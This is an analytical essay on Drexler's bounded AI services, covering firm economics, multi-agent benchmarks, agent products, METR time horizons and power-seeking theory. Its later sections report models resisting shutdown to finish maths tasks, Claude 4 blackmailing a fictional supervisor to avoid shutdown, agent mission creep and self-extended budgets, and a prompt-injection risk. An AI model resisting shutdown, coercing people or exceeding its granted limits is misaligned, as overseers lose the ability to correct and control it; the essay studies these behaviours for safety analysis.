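In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer instead signs one contract under which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But managers make worse decisions as they have more to coordinate, so a firm grows only until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

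The same comparison applies to a model that could either do a step itself or call another service. Suppose a general model can check a contract for 10 cents and a specialist can do it for 4. Sending the specialist the necessary background and checking its answer costs another 3 cents, so calling it saves 3 cents. If understanding the contract requires the history of a long negotiation, those extra steps might cost 8 cents instead, making it cheaper for the general model to do the job itself.

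In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used this kind of reasoning to defend Drexler. Hanson called a wide set of tasks a "lump" if one service could do them much more efficiently than several. He thought Drexler's critics agreed with him that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than their insides. They disagreed about whether efficiency would create lumps big enough to be dangerous if driven by the wrong values.

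Hanson compared the critics' fear to Marx and Engels's prediction that a single monopolist would come to dominate each industry. He wrote that most scholars today don't expect even unregulated firms to become huge. A firm does better to make something itself when the work must be tightly coordinated with its central decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He suggested that people who worry about very large AI firms should remove rules that favor size, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

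Hanson also accused writers on AI risk of treating the history of business and software as irrelevant. Beginners often underestimate how hard it is to build large unstructured software, and he expected much more capable AI systems to need much more internal structure. Since then, developers have given language models a very wide range of abilities by scaling up a fairly uniform design, which one would not have predicted from Hanson's comparison with software. But the products built around the models have become more structured, as he expected.

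His comparison with firms also leaves out the possibility that one company sells thousands of separate services that all run on its model. Narrow services therefore do not guarantee many independent suppliers.

### What copying changes

Firms divide labor partly because people take years to learn a profession and can't transfer their skills directly to a colleague. A firm that needs both a chemist and an accountant usually hires two people. This reason for specializing doesn't apply to software, because a model can learn both subjects in one training run, and every copy then has both.

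Drexler recognized part of this difference. He wrote that people have to learn different subjects in parallel because humans learn slowly. But he thought similar considerations applied to machine learning, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to be general across all of human knowledge. General-purpose models have made that doubt much harder to sustain.

Smith gave three reasons why divided labor is productive. Practice makes each worker more skilful, workers don't lose time switching between tasks, and workers who concentrate on one step invent machines that help with it. Copies of a model don't improve with practice unless developers train them further, and they lose almost no time switching from chemistry to accounting.

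There are still good reasons to split work among AI systems. Small models are cheaper, and several copies can work at once. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so several copies can cover more material than one. A copy that hasn't followed another's reasoning may notice a mistake in it. For Drexler's purposes, the most important reason may be that operators can give each copy only the files and permissions it needs for its part of the job.

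Copying also lowers the costs that Coase described, because copies of a model don't negotiate salaries and can exchange a page of instructions in seconds. But a copy must still use messages to pass on what it has learned about the job, and some of that is lost.

### Compound AI systems

In 2024, Matei Zaharia and colleagues wrote on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory that developers were increasingly getting their best results from systems with several interacting components instead of a single model. They called these "compound AI systems". The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to their article and shortens it to CAIS, which is also the abbreviation for Comprehensive AI Services. Unlike Drexler's services, which must together be able to do any task, a compound system needs only several parts that work together.

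*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts into models, tools and algorithms. The tools include databases and search engines. The algorithms are ordinary code that sends out requests, judges the results, combines them and enforces limits. Developers arrange these parts in a few common patterns. An insurer that handles a claim for a burst pipe could use all of the following:

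- *Retrieval.* Software finds the customer's policy and adds it to the text the model receives, so the model doesn't have to rely on its memory of insurance in general.
- *Chain.* One prompt extracts the facts of the claim, a second compares them with the policy, and a third drafts a letter. Each step produces output in the format the next one needs.
- *Router.* A small program sends simple claims to a cheap model and complicated ones to a stronger model.
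- *Orchestrator with workers.* A lead model decides which questions the claim raises, assigns them to other models and combines their answers.
- *Checker.* A separate model or program compares the letter with the policy before anyone sends it.

According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), retrieval and chains dominate in practice. In a chain, programmers set the order of the steps in advance, so anyone can read what the system will do next. An orchestrator sets the order as it runs, which makes it more flexible but harder to predict, although its messages can still leave a readable record.

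Compound systems also affect the argument between Drexler and Rohin Shah over end-to-end training. The usual training method calculates how a tiny change to each number in a network would change the final result. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that this doesn't work across a system whose parts include search engines and written prompts. Some of the substitutes researchers have developed try out different examples in the prompts, while others use a second language model to criticize the prompts or propose a new arrangement of the parts. Developers can therefore tune a whole system according to its final score, as Shah expected, while changing mostly text that people can read. This fits Drexler's position as long as the parts keep exchanging readable text.

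Common standards make it easier to connect the parts. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives models a uniform way to use outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets an agent publish a description of what it can do so that other agents can send it tasks. With both protocols, a model can choose a service by reading its description, which is a simpler form of the matching Drexler described.

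An agent's choice of tool depends heavily on the tool's description. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that these descriptions vary widely in quality and that a bad one can lead an agent to take an entirely wrong approach. The company had an agent test a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks 40% faster.

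### One agent or several

Anthropic described a system that answers research questions with an orchestrator and workers. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then starts subagents, usually three to five, which search in parallel and report their findings. The lead agent decides whether to search further. Once it has enough information, another agent matches each claim to a source.

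On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Much of the gain came from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the differences in performance on a separate test of web research. A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, so the team cost nearly four times as much as the agent. The extra cost was worthwhile only for valuable tasks with parts that could run in parallel. Anthropic thought most coding tasks were a poor fit because their parts depend too much on one another.

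Delegation also failed in ways that are familiar in firms. Early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic addressed this by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. These instructions are like a small contract for a bounded service, and writing them takes effort, as Coase would have expected.

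Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents that had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement. There were four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the others, agents debated, reported to an orchestrator, or did both.

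| Test | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, compared with single agent | Worst kind of team, compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

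Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely, depending mostly on whether a task had independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although the first two jobs were hardly necessary. These results support Richard Ngo's objection that some tasks don't divide well.

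Kim and colleagues also suggest as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this holds, teams of agents will lose much of their value as models improve. But the table contains exceptions. Some teams improved on office tasks even though the single agent scored 62.9%, and the best team gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below the threshold. The statistical term behind the rule also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

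The experiment didn't test two of the best reasons to divide work. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average, so the results are weak evidence about jobs too long for one context window. Nearly all the teams consisted of copies of one general model, and none used the separately trained specialists that Drexler had in mind. In a small test of 13 mixed teams, those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. But these too were general models, so the comparison doesn't show how specialists would perform.

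Experiments in which a single agent does better are also compatible with the services model, which counts an agent with a bounded job as a service. They mostly show how finely to divide a task and offer little evidence about whether the system in charge needs open-ended goals. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system, for example, directs many others, but its job ends when it delivers the answer.

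### Errors across many steps

Small error rates compound when a job is divided into steps. If a job has ten steps, each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the job succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. A job with a hundred such steps would succeed less than 1% of the time. The same calculation applies to a single agent that works through the steps, but a team can add new errors at each handover.

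People and programs can also check the work at each handover. Suppose a checker examines every step, catches 80% of the errors and has them corrected. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the ten-step job succeeds 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90%. Checking only the finished job is less effective. If the same checker catches 80% of failed jobs and the system retries each of those once, the success rate is about 79%, and every retry repeats all ten steps. This is the strongest practical argument for visible boundaries between services, because they let people and programs stop a mistake before other work depends on it.

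Real checkers may catch far fewer than 80% of errors. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked one another made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. If a checker removed only 22.7% of the errors at each step, the ten-step job would succeed about 67% of the time. Copies of one model may do no better, because they tend to miss the same errors. Ordinary software can be a better checker where it applies, because a program that runs a test doesn't make a language model's mistakes.

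Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Teams whose agents worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in wrong answers. Teams of separate agents failed 63% of the time and single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The amplification estimates did not help predict success once the researchers had accounted for the other differences between teams.

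More communication doesn't always help, either. Teams that combined an orchestrator with discussion among the workers took 44.3 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for teams with only an orchestrator and 7.2 for a single agent. Compared with the orchestrator-only teams, they succeeded slightly less often, and a larger share of their errors came from failed coordination (12.4% versus 1.8%). Agents that can communicate with each other can also coordinate in ways that nobody intended.

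In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of these systems into 14 kinds. Some came from badly specified tasks or roles. Others arose between agents, as when one ignored what another had told it. The rest were failures of checking, such as stopping before anyone had verified the result. Better models should reduce all of these, but a person or system still has to specify the task and decide when the work is good enough.

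## Agent products from 2024 to 2026 as a test of the predictions

Companies began selling AI agents in 2024, so the market now offers some evidence on Drexler's claim that AGI agents have no compelling value beyond what services provide. Agent sales alone don't refute the claim, because Drexler counted an agent that finishes a given job as a service. Sales would count against it only if buyers wanted agents whose work has no set end, or agents that choose their own next job. The test therefore depends on what each product receives from its user and what makes it stop.

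### From single jobs to standing instructions

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent with a command line, a code editor and a browser on its own isolated computer. A user described a job, such as fixing a bug, and Devin planned the steps and carried them out. In October, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let Claude operate ordinary software by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which filled in forms and ordered groceries through a browser on OpenAI's computers. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details.

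Coding agents then moved to the programmer's own machine. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released Codex CLI in April. Both work from the command line, where they read files, edit code and run tests. In July, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which could study a company's competitors and turn the results into slides. It asked permission before consequential actions such as purchases. OpenAI launched it without access to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations because a malicious web page might have tricked the agent into revealing private information.

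The agents of 2026 ran for longer and kept more information about their owners. OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger, became popular in January. It runs on the owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and stores notes in ordinary files. It also checks at regular intervals, without being asked, whether anything needs doing. The same month Cursor, which makes a code editor, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents spent nearly a week writing a web browser. Some planned, others wrote code, and after each round another agent judged whether to continue. The agents produced more than a million lines of code, though outside programmers reported trouble compiling it.

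| Kind of agent | Task and time | Tools | Memory | Spending | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agent (Claude Code, Codex CLI) | One change to a program, minutes to hours | Files and commands on the programmer's machine | The session, plus a file of standing instructions | A subscription allowance or a fee for use | The change is complete, the programmer interrupts, or the allowance runs out |
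| Browser agent (Operator, ChatGPT agent at launch) | One errand or document, usually under an hour | A remote browser or virtual computer | The current job | A quota of jobs, with user approval for purchases | It delivers the result, or the user takes over |
| Long-running coding team (Cursor's experiment) | A whole project, days | A shared store of code | The code and the agents' notes | Whatever the operator will pay | A judging agent or the operator |
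| Personal agent (OpenClaw) | Standing instructions, no set end | The owner's computer and any accounts the owner connects | Notes that last indefinitely | The owner's account with a model provider | The owner switches it off, or the money runs out |

A coding agent normally has all four of Drexler's limits, on task, time, resources and scope. Its user can loosen them. For example, Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting turns off requests for permission. A personal agent may have no firm limit except money. Each chore, such as booking a table, is bounded, but the overall job of looking after someone's affairs is not. That job is a small version of the standing mandate that the drug company in the earlier example could have given an AI manager.

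### How METR measures longer tasks

The best-known evidence that agents can take on bigger jobs comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

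1. People with relevant skills do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the point at which it crosses 80%.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task. With the kind of curve METR uses, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 16/(16 + *t*), which gives 94% for one-hour tasks, 67% for eight-hour tasks and 29% for forty-hour tasks. The task length at 80% success, or at a stricter threshold, is therefore a better guide for someone who wants to hand over work without reviewing it. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and measured at least 16 hours at 50% success and about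 4 hours at 80%.

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320 minutes. These estimates are imprecise. METR corrected its method in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the later value for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

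METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so there is little data on long tasks. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already concluded that METR needed much longer tasks.

METR added tasks in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish still doubles every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable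 Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Time horizons can't settle whether agents are still services. METR sets each task and defines success, so a longer horizon means that a model can do longer bounded jobs, but not that it would do well on open-ended ones. Still, a week-long job contains many more unreviewed decisions than a ten-minute job, even if both have a clear end. The measure also covers mainly software and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from the premise that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task.

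### Longer tasks on paper and at work

Agents do less well on the jobs people actually give them. The most detailed figures are for the laboratories' own research agents. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Despite this rapid improvement, the 50% horizon is a few hours, not a week. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The growth is hard to interpret because researchers may give agents different jobs as the models improve. OpenAI itself made this caution, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

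In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to estimate that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap exists because METR times generally skilled programmers on its tasks. Naam notes that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three to four times too long. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but only a very large error would remove the difference.

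At Epoch AI, Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on the organization's own tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI ability. So for now, someone usually has to check what an agent produces.

### Adoption, activity and output

People still use agents heavily. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and that one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. OpenAI makes these agents, so its researchers are not typical customers.

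Output seems to grow more slowly than activity. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which examined the company's internal data, treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

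In 2025, METR also timed experienced open-source developers on tasks they had chosen from their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, it estimated in February 2026 that developers from the original group were about 18% faster with AI, though plausible values ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered the new result unreliable because many developers held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

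Their reluctance and the heavy use at OpenAI are both evidence of demand, whether or not the tools increase output. These users value agents highly, but they want help with jobs they have chosen. Neither the surveys nor the experiments measure whether they would pay more for an agent that chose the jobs itself.

### Six predictions and their results

| Drexler's prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
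| AI delivers value as services | Held, but an easy test | Buyers pay for finished code, research and errands. His definition is so broad that almost any product would pass. |
| Agents are task-focused | Mostly held until 2026, now weaker | Coding and browser agents finish a job and stop. Personal agents have standing instructions. |
| Deployed systems are stable and don't modify themselves | Held for models, partly failed for products | Using an agent doesn't change its model's weights. Its saved notes, and any new tools it writes for itself, do change what it does. |
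| People keep strategic decisions | Held so far, for a different reason | Models still lack the judgement to take over. Drexler expected people to keep control even when AI advice was excellent. |
| Products combine specialized components | Mostly failed | One general model reads the screen, plans and writes the code. Specialization lies mainly in prompts, tools and permissions. |
| There is little incentive to build general agents | Failed for general-purpose agents, undecided for AGI agents | The leading laboratories compete to sell them. None of the products above pursues open-ended goals of its own. |

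Of the predictions, the one about specialized components failed most clearly. In section 15.4, Drexler expected that a system that needed vision and planning would have a separate component for each, and that a self-driving car that talked with its passengers would have still more. Claude's computer use instead relied on the same model to interpret a screenshot and decide where to click. Users of such an agent can't inspect what passes between its vision and its planning, which they could do if the two were separate components.

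The prediction about stability is harder to judge. The model inside an agent stays fixed, but a file of notes can make it behave differently on each machine. An owner can read, correct or delete the notes, which nobody can do with a change to a network's weights. But developers can't test in advance the combination of model and notes that an owner will have after six months.

The prediction about strategic decisions hasn't yet been tested under the conditions Drexler had in mind, in which AI makes those decisions better than people do. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them, according to Infobae. If people keep decisions because AI is worse at making them, we can infer little about what they will do once it is better.

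### Bounded services or a slide toward agency

A defender of the services model can accept nearly everything in this history. A system that works for a week on a programming project is still a service if somebody set the project and the budget. Companies built these products without a self-modifying AGI agent. The most popular uses produce results that buyers can check, such as working code. Companies have also added approval steps, isolated computers and spending limits because customers want them.

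Critics such as Gwern and Richard Ngo would point out that agents moved from a remote browser to the owner's files and accounts, from no memory to lasting notes, and from minutes of work to days. Each step made the product more convenient, so products could become more like an AGI agent without any vendor wanting one. The judging agent in Cursor's experiment also decided when to stop, which Drexler's model leaves to a client or to a limit set in advance. A service may also exceed its task. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi described "mission creep" as common in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

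Longer tasks and rising use fit both accounts. So do the limits on today's products, because owners have a reason to limit unreliable agents whichever account is right. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices a month and each wrong payment costs the company $100. A clerk who approves every payment costs $800 a month and catches every mistake. If the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, the clerk prevents $2,000 of losses a month, but at 0.5% the clerk prevents only $500. The company saves money by removing the approval step once the error rate falls below 0.8%.

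If Drexler is right, most owners below that rate will still give agents separate jobs, each with an end point and a budget. A new service would do the work about as well as one that keeps running, and with less risk. If his critics are right, owners will drop these limits, and vendors who keep them will lose customers. This is close to Peter McCluskey's test of whether competition forces broad goals on developers.

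Invoice processing, customer support and routine software maintenance are good places to test the predictions, since agents are likely to become reliable there early. Vendors could report how many jobs begin without a request from a person, and how often agents extend their own time, budget or permissions without asking. The second figure matters more, because a thousand jobs scheduled each day can still be separate services, but a budget doesn't limit an agent that can raise it.

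## Whether bounded tasks remove the motive to seek power

An agent that raises its own budget is acquiring resources, which is one of the goals Bostrom expected almost any capable agent to pursue. In section 19 of his report, Drexler argues that a system has reason to pursue such goals only if it is trying to achieve something that outlasts its present task. His argument turns one of Bostrom's theses against the other:

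1. The instrumental convergence thesis applies to agents whose final goals concern the future.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can serve nearly any goal. A superintelligent-level system can therefore have a goal that ends with its task.
3. For such a system, power that pays off later has no value, and acquiring it wastes effort.
4. Developers can train systems not to waste effort, including effort spent on planning.
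5. A service can therefore be highly intelligent and have no motive to seek power.

This reading of Bostrom is fair, because he claimed only that the thesis holds for "a wide range" of goals. Drexler again uses translation as his example of an exception, since making a translation system more intelligent would not enlarge its goal. Training might still give a system some other goal, but that is a separate problem. The most disputable claim is that power is useless to a system whose goal ends with its task.

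### Minsky's chess player

Drexler himself reports a counterexample from Marvin Minsky, who remarked to him around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. This goal is narrow but not bounded. Although the game ends at checkmate and the player need not care about anything afterwards, "best possible" sets no level of play that is good enough, so more computing power always helps a little.

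A deadline rules out only those ways of gaining power that take too long to help with the task. If a game-playing AI has three minutes for each move, building a chip factory can't improve its next move, but taking over other people's computers might, if it takes only seconds.

The objective also needs a penalty for taking resources the client didn't offer. In a made-up example, a task is worth 100 points and a system completes it with probability 0.95, for an expected score of 95. Unoffered computing power would raise the probability to 0.99 and the expected score to 99. If the objective subtracts 6 points for taking that power, the expected score falls to 93, so the system does better without it. Without the penalty, the system scores higher by taking the power, even though the task ends on time either way.

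To deter the system from using forbidden means, the penalty has to exceed the value of the task multiplied by the increase in the chance of success, which is 100 × 0.04 = 4 here. If a harder task gave the system a 10% chance of success by permitted means and a 90% chance by forbidden ones, the gain would be 100 × 0.8 = 80, and a penalty of 6 would be too small. Developers would need a much higher penalty, or a rule that no gain can outweigh, and they would have to choose it before knowing how hard each task will be.

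A deadline alone does not make a bounded service safe, because safety also depends on what the service's objective penalizes. Drexler requires objectives to penalize resource use and side effects, and he considers such penalties natural for AI services. They are natural for resources the owner pays for, but much less so for harm to strangers, which the owner can ignore unless the law or the developer makes it count.

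### What the theorems about power assume

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of when an agent's best strategy involves gaining power. Rohin Shah, who debated the services model with Drexler, was a co-author. The paper describes the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between, collecting a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next state, and at γ = 1 it cares only about its long-run average reward.

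They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the totals comparable when γ changes.

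Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down permanently and entering a corridor that leads to two rooms, either of which it can stay in forever. Shutdown, the corridor and each room have rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the agent cares only about the long run, shutdown is the best option in one case out of three, or one in a hundred if there are 99 rooms. An agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) compares only shutdown and the corridor. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

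Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't require random rewards. In many environments, if any reward function's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, most of the resulting reward functions make it optimal for an agent that doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1) to avoid being shut down.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that in environments with enough symmetry, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. A service whose goal ends with its task is an exception. Once the work is done, it values every later state equally, so it gains nothing from having more options. This supports Drexler's argument for bounded tasks. But the result holds for every discount factor γ above 0, so even an agent that discounts the future heavily can have reason to gain power it can use soon.

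The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, but real systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a version for agents that are only nearly optimal. The larger limitation is that the theorems describe "most reward functions" and may not hold for the ones developers choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

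Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap in 2023. They assumed that training determines an agent's rewards only in the situations it has encountered, and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely. In a new situation, shutdown is then only one of many options, so the agent seldom prefers it. The philosopher Thorstad rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and he argues that current models generalize in much the same way. If he is right, a system trained on thousands of bounded tasks should usually respect the limits of a new one.

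### Agents that don't care how long they run

A system whose goal ends with its task has no reason to survive afterwards, but it still has a reason to survive until the task is done. A system halfway through translating a novel will finish it only if it keeps running. Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

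Thornley's remedy is an agent with preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It would rather do well than badly in an hour, and rather do well than badly in a day, but it has no preference between the hour and the day. It therefore gains nothing by buying itself time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid games, in which the agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game. They measured two things:

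- *Neutrality* is −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*), where P(*l*) is the probability that the game lasts for length *l*. With two possible lengths it equals 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

The agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality. Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent prolongs the game and collects 100. A neutral agent picks each length half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins but still gets a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad doubts that this loss is necessary, because an agent that cares about what people want can take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying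 on would be harmful.

The services model has a simpler way to get a similar result. The client sets the length of the job, so the agent can't choose between lengths and doesn't need to be indifferent between them. This works only while the client controls the limit. An agent that can extend its own time is in the same position as the agent in Cullen's game, which has a button to press.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

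Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risk, tested how models behave when a shutdown interrupts a task. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

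These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt explained that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

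Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter standard that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Without instructions about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Telling it that it must allow shutdown raised this to 84%, and a clearer statement of priorities raised it to 100%. Compliance stayed at 100% when the team added that a newer model would replace it. The most important result for the services model is that Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time when shutdown came after the task was complete.

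The DeepMind team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. One of the Palisade researchers later agreed that it came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. A critic answered that this is what instrumental convergence has always meant, since an agent needs no lasting wish to live if it works out in each new job that staying on helps. He expected the tendency to grow as developers train systems on longer jobs, and he doubted that prompts could forbid every harmful shortcut individually. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if a system takes its goals from its instructions, people can put limits in those instructions too. Drexler's model depends on this reply holding for systems far more capable than those in the experiment.

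Thorstad thinks the Palisade study is weak evidence of a dangerous tendency. It covers one task in which resistance harms nobody, and he says the resistance came mainly from Grok 4. That is true only of the runs with instructions, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in runs without them.

In a second experiment from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This looks more like self-preservation than finishing a set of maths problems does, but the researchers had designed the scenario to give Claude both the means to make a threat and someone to threaten.

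*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a prompting method for ethical reasoning, repeated the blackmail scenario and a related one in which a model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario the models refused or hedged, and many of the hedged responses were refusals cut off by the length limit. Newer models may behave better, or these widely published scenarios may have appeared in their training data. The paper calls for harder and less public tests.

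### Unsanctioned actions during tests

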